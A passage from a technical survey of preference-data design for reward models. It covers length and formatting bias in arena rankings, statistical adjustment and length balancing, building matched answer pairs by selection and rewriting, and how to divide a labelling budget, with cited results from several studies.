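where σ is the logistic function. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is the weight that the fit estimates for it. For a feature with values a and b in the two answers,

z = (a − b)/(a + b),

which LMSYS then normalises so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give z = 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

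*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the arena's model and refitted it. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar model to 1,571 choices by clinicians, who compared answers to their own medical questions.

| Weight in the fit | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | MedArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.118 (not significant) |
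| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | −0.399 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.631 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.085 (not significant) |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 | not included |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one normalised unit longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. Adjusting the 2024 ranking for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

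The weight on each feature depends on which other features are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists are usually longer. A team that adjusts only for formatting therefore also unintentionally corrects for part of the effect of length.

The clinicians' preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, yet length had no significant weight once the fit included formatting. Clinicians may still care about length, because the interval for its weight, −0.07 to 0.32, includes the arena's value. The weights on bold text and lists also have wide intervals. They may have opposite signs because bold text and lists often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a small dataset. The adjustment changed the overall ranking little, although the leading model lost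 first place. Ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96.

A single weight for tone may not suit every prompt. In the 2025 arena data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the second result to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

### When adjustment goes wrong

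Adjustment depends on a formula for how length affects choices, and that formula may not match the true relationship. The arena uses proportional differences in length, whereas Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that uses the difference in token count. In that leaderboard's data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the answers they were compared with won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

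People may also respond to which answer is longer but hardly at all to how much longer it is. Suppose the longer answer always gains 0.5 points of score, and that half the pairs differ by 100 words and half by 900. A straight line fitted to these effects through the origin has a slope of about 0.0006 points per word. Adjusting with this line removes only 0.06 of the 0.5 points from the pairs that differ by 100 words and slightly too much, 0.55, from the others. Pairs matched on length avoid this problem because a length difference of zero has no effect, however larger differences affect the score.

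Yang and colleagues sorted the lawyers' 1,530 original comparisons into four groups by the gap in word count. The better answer won 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% of the time, from the smallest gap to the largest, and a regression showed no significant effect of the size of the gap. But reversing the gap reduced the win rate by 27 points, so an analyst with only the original choices might have wrongly concluded that length hardly mattered.

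The regression had little chance of finding this effect because the better answer was the shorter one in only 0.7% of the original comparisons, or about 11. If we code each pair only by which answer is better and which is longer, the two codes have a correlation of 0.986. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is then 36, so 1,530 pairs determine the separate effects about as well as 42 pairs with no correlation would. The inverted pairs added more comparisons in which the better answer was shorter. A designer can check for this problem before buying labels if they have an independent indication of quality, such as the instructions that produced each answer.

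Adjustment also goes wrong when a style feature is correlated with quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Suppose every extra 100 words add useful content worth 0.3 points, and people's preference for length itself adds 0.1. A leaderboard estimates one strength per chatbot and doesn't measure what each answer contains, so its length weight includes both effects, for a total of 0.4 points per 100 words. A chatbot that writes 100 more words than its rivals, all useful, then loses 0.4 points when it should lose at most 0.1, which is the same error as overmatching.

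Scale AI's leaderboard may show how an adjustment can remove credit for real quality. It adjusts for loading time as well as length, because people tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from 2nd place to 7th. If reasoning makes answers better as well as slower, part of that drop came from removing credit for better answers. Adjusting for length may have the same problem, since about a third of the clinicians who explained their choices to Wu and colleagues mentioned depth and detail, which are difficult to provide in fewer words.

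### Adjustment inside a reward model

For a reward model, the two strengths become the scores r(q, A) and r(q, B) of two answers to a prompt q. Engineers could fit

σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B) + γz)

and then train the policy on r alone. But there is a difficulty that leaderboards don't have. A chatbot's strength is a single number, whereas r comes from a neural network that reads the whole answer and can work out its length. The network can therefore put the effect of length into r, and the labels fit equally well however r and γz divide it between them.

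One solution is to add a penalty that forces the division. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, r for quality and s for formatting, whose sum has to predict people's choices. If n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples, they add

λ(|ρ(r, n)| − ρ(s, n))

to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then pushes r towards no correlation with formatting and s towards a high one. Bold text was so rare that many batches contained none, which made the correlations unstable. Grouping the answers with bold text together, and skipping the penalty in batches without any, solved this.

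Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that such methods assume a straight-line relationship between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up whatever length bias the data contain. A small second network then learns a curve f that predicts the score from length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model on people's choices, but add a penalty of |ρ(r, f(length))|, the absolute correlation between the reward r and the curve's prediction. They alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the curve stays accurate as the bias changes. The fitted curves rise steeply for short answers, flatten for longer ones and sometimes dip slightly for the longest.

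Bias fitting improves the shape of the correction but does not separate length bias from real differences in quality. The small network's only input is length, so its curve includes every reason why longer answers score higher, good or bad. Penalising all correlation with that curve assumes that longer answers are no better on average. In a dataset where they are better, the method would penalise even a perfect quality score.

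### What removing length costs

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the loss on WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 human comparisons of answers to open questions. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on length-balanced data. In the balanced set, pairs are grouped by length difference in steps of ten tokens, and within each group the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. They also tested their own method, in which the weight on length depends on the prompt.

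| Result on WebGPT | Ordinary | Length-balanced | Prompt-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 63.2% |
| Errors where people chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 30.5% |
| Errors where people chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 46.6% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

Balancing more than doubled the errors in the second row. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and say their questions need longer answers. But they sorted the pairs by which answer had won, not by what the prompt required. Some of these prompts may have needed a short answer, and people may have preferred the longer one for other reasons. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to make more errors in the second row and fewer in the third, whether or not the preference was justified.

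The fall in overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. The error rates imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would be about as accurate as the balanced reward model. If part of people's preference for length is a bias, a reward model without that bias should agree with them less often. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about the slight loss of accuracy in their own experiments.

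However, balancing may overcorrect. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs at some length difference. Engineers can balance these pairs by keeping all those that the shorter answer won and two thirds of those that the longer answer won. In every such pair, the longer answer's odds of winning fall by a third, which is the same as subtracting log(1.5), or 0.41 points, from its score. The subtraction is the same whether the extra length is padding or analysis. Balancing therefore removes the whole association between length and winning, including the part that comes from better content.

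The results fit this account. The balanced reward model's scores fell slightly as answers got longer. The policy trained on it wrote answers less than half as long as those from the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and 37% shorter than the answers before RLHF. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies, the balanced one won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. This is weaker evidence against the balanced policy than it seems, because GPT-4o may share GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

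A stronger result is that the policy trained with a prompt-dependent length weight beat the ordinary one, winning 37% of comparisons and losing 28%, although its answers were about 13% shorter. A taste for length can't explain that. The method computes the score as

r(q, A) + g(q) · s(q, A),

where s is an output that tracks length and g(q) is a weight that the reward model computes from the prompt. It extends the idea of a separate length weight for each topic to individual prompts. Its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. With two other base models, it did better than the balanced data but slightly worse than the ordinary reward model.

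The loss of accuracy from balancing also varied between datasets. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points on Anthropic's comparisons, but by 6.5 on technical questions from Stack Exchange. One possible reason is that balancing removed about half of the correlation between score and length on Anthropic's data (from 0.66 to 0.32), but nearly all of it on Stack Exchange (from 0.36 to about zero).

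Deleting pairs to control for formatting worked less well than adjusting for it. Zhang and colleagues tried removing every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which left 43% of the data. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell from 71% to 64% for difficult conversations and from 83% to 76% for safety. The version with two outputs kept all the pairs, scored 73% and 83%, and was about as neutral towards bold text and lists. Much of the loss from deletion may be due to the smaller dataset, but that is still a drawback of deleting pairs.

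### When the prompt asks for a particular length

If a user asks for 200 words or fewer, length is part of the task. A reward model that ignores length will not penalize an answer for exceeding the limit, and one that scores longer answers higher may reward it.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that reward models' bias toward longer answers does not help them apply instructions about length. They trained several reward models on ordinary human comparisons, then replaced each test prompt with an empty one or an unrelated question. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models picked the same answer as before in more than 85% of pairs. On pairs where only one answer met a stated length limit, their accuracy was no better than chance. Adding length limits to the prompts in ordinary training pairs trained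 the models to check length but made them worse at judging content.

Their alternative reverses the usual comparison by holding the answer fixed and changing the prompt. Suppose people preferred a 300-word answer A to a 150-word answer B, and write q′ for the same prompt with a limit of 200 words added. The reward model learns from two comparisons:

P(A fits q better than q′) = σ(r(q, A) − r(q′, A))
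P(B fits q′ better than q) = σ(r(q′, B) − r(q, B)).

The limit should lower the score in the first comparison, because A breaks it, and raise the score in the second, because B meets it. Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so any general preference for length cancels out. Because the two comparisons require opposite changes, the reward model has to compare the answer's length with the limit and can't succeed by always raising or always lowering the score when there is a limit.

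Cai and colleagues report that this method reduced length bias and improved how well models followed length instructions. The labels come from counting words, so they take almost no work to produce, but they assume that a 150-word answer deserves a higher score when the user sets a limit that it happens to meet. That isn't obvious, and nobody checked it with people. An error in this assumption matters little for the policy as long as it affects only the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

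### Choosing between the methods

Matching on length works best when a set of pairs has a narrow purpose, such as finding out whether readers prefer a direct tone to a cautious one. The two answers can then differ in tone but be equally long, so the analyst doesn't need a formula for the effect of length. The dataset then needs other pairs that differ in length to show how long answers should be.

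Adjustment works for ordinary pairs if the better answer is often the shorter one. When the correlation between length and other aspects of quality is 0.7, the variance of the estimated weights is about twice what it would be with no correlation. If the correlation is much higher, as in the lawyers' original data, the designer should create the missing combinations by lengthening some weaker answers and shortening some better ones. A few hundred such pairs can also test an adjustment a team has already made. If the adjusted reward model mispredicts which answer people choose after the lengths are reversed, the formula for length is probably wrong or the length weight includes some of the effect of quality.

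Leaving length alone makes sense when annotators read the way the eventual users will and the aim is only to satisfy those users. People who request a story or a detailed explanation may want a long answer. Even then, the pairs should include answers longer than any the team wants the policy to write. Otherwise the reward model gets no data on the length at which people lose patience, and the policy may write answers far longer than that.

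Random assignment is still the best default for bold text and lists. A small share of biased pairs can create a preference for this formatting, so a small share of well-chosen pairs may be enough to prevent it.

Prompts that specify a length need their own treatment in the fit. An ordinary length adjustment would partly cancel the annotators' objection to an answer that is too long. It is better to leave these prompts out of that adjustment and record how far each answer exceeds the limit, for example

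e = max(0, words − limit),

so that the reward model can learn a separate penalty for e. Requests for a minimum length need the corresponding measure of how far an answer falls short. Some of the pairs should contain one answer that meets the limit and one that breaks it, with the better content sometimes in the answer that breaks it. Labels on those pairs show how much quality people will give up to stay within the limit. In other pairs both answers should comply, so that the reward model also learns what makes a good answer of the length requested.

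## Building matched pairs by selection and by rewriting

A model's two answers to the same prompt seldom match in length while differing in tone, and the better answer is seldom the shorter one. A designer who needs such pairs can generate many answers and select those that fit, or edit an answer so that only the chosen variable changes. With selection, people judge text exactly as the policy wrote it, but the designer can use only the combinations the policy produces. Rewriting can supply almost any combination, but an edit often changes more than the designer intended.

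### Selecting pairs within a tolerance

Selection takes five steps:

1. Generate a candidate pool for each prompt, usually from the model in training.
2. Measure the variables to match, such as word count, and the variable under study, such as tone.
3. Set a tolerance for each matched variable before anyone labels a pair. For length, the longer answer might have at most 10% more words than the shorter one.
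4. List every pair within the tolerance and keep those that differ in the variable under study.
5. Record the discarded answers, with their measurements and the reason for discarding them.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to one prompt and the designer matches them only on length.

| Words in the answer | Partners within 10% |
|---|---|
| 120 | none |
| 150 | 160 |
| 160 | 150, 172 |
| 172 | 160 |
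| 210 | 225 |
| 225 | 210, 240 |
| 240 | 225 |
| 390 | none |

Eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 4 are close enough in length to keep. If each answer may appear only once, 2 pairs are left. The shortest and longest answers appear in none of the 4 pairs. A tolerance of 25% would give 8 pairs and include the 120-word answer, but not the 390-word one.

The record of discarded answers shows which kinds of output will go unlabelled. Answers in the pool ranged from 120 to 390 words, but the matched answers range only from 150 to 240. If training pushes the policy towards 400-word answers, the reward model will have to score them without labels on any answer that long. The discarded answers are still useful in unmatched pairs.

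The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so a larger pool quickly yields more matches. If one pair in seven matches, as here, 16 answers give about 17 matched pairs. Matching on more variables reduces that number. If a second variable also matches in one pair in seven, independently of length, eight answers give only 0.6 matched pairs on average, and getting back to 4 takes about 20 answers. With a third such variable, it takes about 53. When more pairs match than the budget allows, the designer can rank them by how much information they add.

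Matching within a tolerance leaves small differences between the answers. If the better answer is slightly longer in nine accepted pairs out of ten, length still predicts which answer is better. Matching also favours unusual answers. Where good answers tend to be long, a good answer that matches a weak one in length is probably terse for a good answer, and the weak one is probably wordy for a weak answer, so people's choices may partly reflect a liking for concision.

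Clerical mistakes can pair unrelated texts. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned a set of moral judgements into pairs by joining neighbouring entries with opposite labels, and found that about half of the pairs combined unrelated texts. Five reward models scored between 48% and 72% on the faulty set, but between 39% and 89% on properly matched pairs. Some of that change may come from dropping the long texts that had no partner. Saving an identifier with every output and reading a sample of the finished pairs would catch such errors early.

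### When the candidates are too alike

Selection fails if the pool doesn't contain the difference under study. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when the difference is one of values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday prompts. Some answers expressed traditional values and others secular ones, and some stressed security and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Among sets of four answers sampled separately from one model, only 15% on average contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security.

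If all prompts and models behaved alike, the first figure would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional. About 8% of random pairs would then contain exactly one traditional answer. If one in seven of these pairs also matched on length, only about one random pair in 90 would be usable for studying this difference.

Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help. Asking one model for four answers at once, and telling it that they should "represent diverse values", worked better. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security to 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

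They then trained policies on different candidate pools, with an AI judge that always preferred one of the four values. When the candidates were sampled separately, fine-tuned policies expressed that value better than the starting model only about half the time, even when 21 models supplied the candidates. With varied sets from a single model, this rose to 70–90%. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results for every pool, the figures allow a fair comparison of the pools but don't show how well the method would capture real people's preferences.

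The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At the start of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer. Including the ordinary answer means that some labels cover the kind of text a model writes by default.

Varied candidates still need matching, because answers that express different values may also differ in length or tone. The instruction also has to fit the question, since asking for diverse values won't necessarily produce answers that differ in technical depth.

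### Rewriting an answer to change one variable

To build a pair by rewriting, the designer starts with a single output and specifies what should change and what should stay the same. A person or program makes the edit, and the designer checks that it followed both parts of the instruction before using the pair.

Simple rules are enough for some variables. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used sentence templates in which only the gendered expression changes, with 240 pairs for each comparison of male, female and neutral forms. *DynaCF* (2026) describes rules that alter surface cues in ordinary text, mathematics and code while keeping the main content. When the rules produce no valid edit, the original example stays in the training data with its usual weight.

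Changing length without changing meaning usually takes a language model. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to build two types of pairs:

- *Same content, different length.* The model adds or removes filler and repetition, or paraphrases the answer.
- *Different content, similar length.* The model removes details, substitutes information or otherwise changes the substance while keeping the length about the same.

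They sorted answers into five length groups and treated answers in the same group as equally long. This is coarse, since two answers of nearly the same length count as different if they fall on either side of a boundary. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one and generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs. Automatic checks removed fewer than 1% of these, so either the edits nearly always worked or the checks were lenient.

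Kim and colleagues used the same-content pairs to diagnose length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They replaced A with versions that had the same meaning but B's length, or B with versions that had the same meaning but A's length, and scored the pairs again. If the ranking reversed in more than half of these comparisons, they attributed the original preference to length bias. They did so for 47% of 49,861 pairs.

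For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of A with worse content and similar length. The first label is weaker because it comes from the reward model's own reversed ranking, so it carries over that model's other errors. If shortening A removed something that people valued, B may rank higher because of that loss rather than because A is shorter.

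| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard benchmark | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy where people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Trained policy's win rate | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Trained policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The reward model no longer systematically chose long answers that people had rejected, but guessing would score 50% on either of the first two rows. The second test also can't detect overcorrection, because a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. On a harder benchmark, the published average rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%.

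The results for the policy are more encouraging. An automatic evaluator compared its answers with those of another language model, and the policy won more often even though its answers were 45% shorter. The method clearly reduced verbosity, but the reward model's accuracy provides little evidence that it got better at evaluating content.

### Rewriting twice

Language models often make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

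The proposed solution is to rewrite the rewrite, changing the target variable back. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

The algebra is simple. Let s be the score without the target variable, w the effect of that variable, and c the effect of the rewriter's other changes. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives

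(s + w) − (s + c) = w − c.

Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

(s + w + c) − (s + c) = w.

Rewriting twice works under two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend, on average, on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must not depend on the target variable. Typos fit the first assumption, because GPT-4o corrects them in either direction. Length may not fit it, because a model may add a fact to lengthen an answer or drop one to shorten it. The two rewrites then differ in facts as well as length, and rewriting twice doesn't remove the difference in facts.

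Reber and colleagues tested the method in two cases where the true effect should be close to zero. As they strengthened a misleading correlation in the data, the method's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved away from it. For several widely used reward models, the method also gave a smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

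When people compare two rewrites, the rewriter's style appears in both and is less likely to influence their choice. But then neither answer is the policy's own text. Using the policy as the rewriter could bring the rewrites closer to its usual output, if it follows editing instructions reliably.

### Comparing people with reward models on five biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues applied double rewriting to five features that reward models may overvalue. For each feature, they built 100 pairs in which one version had more of it. Three people and four reward models judged each pair. The reward models had all learned from the same 80,000 preference pairs. The last column shows how retraining for each feature changed how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges.

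| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more | People chose it | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 |
| Lists and similar structure | 89.5% | about as often | +4.7 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.1 |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | about 50% | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −22.8 |

When a fixed answer was padded, people usually preferred the shorter version. Longer answers tended to win in the arena votes, but probably because answers that naturally differ in length often differ in content too. A designer therefore needs to know whether the longer answers in a set of pairs are merely padded or also differ in content.

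Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned their biases from imbalances in the training data. This explanation fits the bias toward structure. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The explanation fits length and vagueness less well, because the longer answer won only 46% of the time, and when only one answer was vague, it won about 4% of the time. The reward models may instead have learned to score highly something that often accompanies these features, such as covering many points.

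The researchers took pairs in which neither answer showed the bias, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and retrained the models to prefer the original winner over the altered answer. They mixed in ordinary arena comparisons to keep the training data varied. After training on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' rate of choosing the longer version fell to 45.2%, the version with more jargon to about 23%, and the vaguer version to 38.5%. Scores on a standard benchmark fell by only about 0.9%.

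In these added pairs the feature always loses, so they can only push its weight down, and nothing in them shows where to stop. That suits jargon and vagueness, which the reward models overvalued. It is a poor fit for lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did. The researchers attribute the increased disagreement on structure and sycophancy to such overcorrection. (With 100 pairs per feature, the changes of three to five points could also be chance.)

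Human labels on the matched pairs would limit how far training pushes the two scores apart. If people choose the longer version 33.7% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the longer version's score is log(0.663/0.337), or about 0.68 points, below the other's. The reward model would then learn how much people dislike padding.

### Improving an answer by revising it

A designer can also edit an answer to make it better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CLAIR, in which a stronger model revises an answer from the model in training, changing as little as possible to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. In one example, the revision kept the answer's outline but corrected a count of restaurants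 from two to three.

The researchers compared this with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on each dataset, without a reward model, and tested it on hard questions with known answers. They used both DPO and their own objective, APO. DPO requires only that the preferred answer become more probable relative to the other, while APO also specifies whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. The table shows the largest improvement at any of 18 points in training.

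| How the pair was made | Shared words | Gain with APO | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer and its revision | 43% | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| Two answers from the trained model, AI judge | 39% | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Answers from other models, AI judge | 18% | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| Original answer and a new one by the stronger model | 24% | −1.70 | −5.00 |

The first and last rows are the most informative comparison. The stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote the preferred answer in both, so the source of the better text can't explain the difference of more than nine points. The closer match between the paired answers probably does. When paired answers differ in many ways, training can widen the gap between them by changing features unrelated to quality.

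The advantage of revisions over ordinary pairs is less certain. With DPO, pairs of answers from the trained model worked better than pairs made by revision. The model's own pairs also did better on a second test, in which an AI judge compared answers. The revisions shared only 43% of their words with the originals, hardly more than two separate answers from the same model did. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that it is hard to improve an answer with a very small change, and suggest testing different amounts of revision.

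CLAIR also creates a confound, because the stronger model's style appears only in preferred answers. The test questions had known answers, so style alone probably doesn't account for the gain. But a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise the stronger model's phrasing instead of the improvement. Having the stronger model also make some answers worse would put its style in both preferred and rejected answers.

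The revisions were also unlikely outputs for the original model. After training, the model still gave its old answers a higher probability than the revised ones on held-out pairs, although the gap narrowed. Labels on revisions therefore need to be supplemented with labels on ordinary outputs, which make up most of what the policy writes at first.

### What narrow edits leave out

Researchers tried similar edits on text classifiers before trying them on reward models, with mixed results. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "the two children are eating" follows from "two children are eating pizza", but "the two children are drinking" doesn't. A model trained only on edits that change the verb may learn to check the verb and ignore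 the number of children.

Joshi and He proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the useful features can produce larger errors than using no edits. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the useful features' combined squared strength. The unedited useful features stay the same while the label flips, so they look as unreliable as the spurious ones.

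Their experiments showed the same pattern. A classifier trained on examples with inserted words scored 79% on new insertions, compared with 75% for one trained on ordinary examples. On edits that involved negation, the classifier trained on insertions scored 55% and the one trained on ordinary examples scored 69%. Including more types of edits in a dataset of the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset.

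Editing can also strengthen an existing bias. People often created contradictions by adding words such as "not", so the edited data linked negation to contradiction even more strongly. On test examples where that link fails, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already found that edited examples gave no advantage over a similar number of ordinary ones.

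The danger is somewhat smaller with preference pairs. A classifier treats the original and the edited sentence as separate examples with opposite labels, so the features they share appear not to predict the label. In a preference pair, the shared features cancel, so a pair that differs only in vagueness should have little effect on the weight for factual accuracy, even in a neural reward model with shared parameters. This may be why the five-bias study found little loss on the standard benchmark.

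But if a project spends most of its budget on comparing pairs that differ in padding or jargon, its reward model may learn little about factual errors or missing steps.

### Checking and combining the two routes

Each rewritten pair needs to be checked to confirm that the edit made the intended change and no others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes one procedure for pairs like those in the five-bias study. A language model makes a minimal edit to add the bias to a rejected answer. A judge then sees both answers in random order and decides which has better substance and which shows the bias. The pair stays in the dataset only if the edited answer alone shows the bias and the original winner is still better. The procedure started with 500 sampled pairs for every bias found. After these checks and a length filter, between 528 and 811 pairs remained for each of three reward models. The judge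 may miss the same problems as the model that made the edit, so people should read some of the accepted and rejected pairs.

When an edit's side effects are hard to avoid, pairs labeled as ties can help separate them from the intended change. Srivastava and colleagues expected edits to one aspect of quality, such as clarity, to also change features like length, so they included edited pairs among their ties. If an edit improves clarity and adds 30 words, the reward model learns the combined effect from the ordinary label and learns from the tie that the extra words have no value by themselves.

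Selection is the better starting point when the policy already produces the needed combinations, because the answers keep the policy's own style and there are no edits to check. Rewriting is worth the extra work for rare combinations, such as a correct answer in an unfriendly tone. If an edit would change nearly every sentence, it may be simpler to generate a new answer to a specification, as Yang and colleagues did to lengthen the weaker legal answers.

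A project can also combine selection and rewriting. The designer first selects matched pairs from the pool, then checks the discarded outputs for missing combinations and creates those by rewriting. Editing the better answer in half of the new pairs and the weaker one in the other half keeps the rewriter's style from becoming a sign of quality. The record for each pair should include the original text, the edit instruction and the rewriter's name, so analysts can later test whether the edited answers won more often than they should have.

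## Dividing the labelling budget between matched and unmatched pairs

A designer may have ordinary pairs, pairs matched on length, and pairs in which the weaker answer is longer. Each kind gives a different amount of information about each weight, so the designer has to decide how many of each to send to annotators.

### One thousand labels

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team can afford 1,000 labels and wants to estimate two weights, one for quality (say, the number of correct facts) and one for length. In ordinary pairs, the differences in quality and length have a correlation of 0.8, and both are scaled to have a variance of 1. People's choices are close to even, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for every pair.

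With 1,000 ordinary pairs, the information matrix has 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 in both places on the diagonal and 0.8 × 250 = 200 in the other two. If the team adjusts for length when it fits the reward model, each estimated weight has a variance of

1 / [250 × (1 − 0.8²)] = 0.0111,

or a standard error of about 0.105. The table compares other ways to spend the same budget.

| Pairs labelled | Variance of quality weight | Variance of length weight |
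|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 matched on length, full spread in quality | 0.0040 | not identified |
| 1,000 matched on length, filtered from ordinary pairs | 0.0111 | not identified |
| 500 ordinary, 500 matched with full spread | 0.0059 | 0.0118 |
| 500 ordinary, 500 matched by filtering | 0.0111 | 0.0151 |
| 800 ordinary, 200 with the length difference reversed | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |

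When matched pairs differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, a thousand of them determine the quality weight as precisely as about 2,800 ordinary pairs, but they give no information about length.

Filtering produces much less informative pairs because quality and length usually rise together, so two answers of equal length tend to be close in quality too. The variance of the quality difference falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the variance of the estimated weight returns to 0.0111. The team can no longer estimate the length weight and gains no precision, although it doesn't need a formula for the effect of length.

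Matching therefore helps when it preserves the spread in quality. Rewriting can do this because the designer chooses how much better one answer should be. Selecting pairs from a larger pool can also do this. If the quality differences follow a normal distribution, keeping the 27% of filtered pairs with the largest quality gaps brings the variance back to 1. This requires almost four times as many candidates and some forecast of quality before labelling, such as scores from an earlier reward model. A poor forecast restores less of the spread.

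Compared with using only ordinary pairs, splitting the budget evenly between ordinary and full-spread matched pairs nearly halves the variance of the quality weight and raises the variance of the length weight by only 6%. The matched pairs give a more precise estimate of the quality weight, which makes it easier to separate the effect of length from that of quality in the ordinary pairs. If about 22% of the budget goes to matched pairs, both variances are lower than with ordinary pairs alone, at 0.0080 for quality and 0.0102 for length.

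Reversing the length difference, as in the experiment with lawyers, helps even more. In the last row of the table, the better answer tends to be shorter in 200 pairs, with a correlation of −0.8, and both variances fall by more than half. However, someone has to create these pairs, and the analysis again depends on a formula for length.

### D-optimal design

Comparing a few mixtures by hand is easy with two features, but a reward model may have thousands. D-optimal design, the most reliable of the selection rules that Shen and colleagues compared, ranks the mixtures by a single number, the determinant of the information matrix, and picks the highest. With both features in the units above, the determinant divided by 250² is 0.36 for ordinary pairs alone, 0.39 with 22% matched pairs, 0.34 with half matched pairs and 0.77 with 200 reversed pairs.

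A program can build such a design one pair at a time. If M is the information matrix so far, adding a pair with feature differences x multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x.

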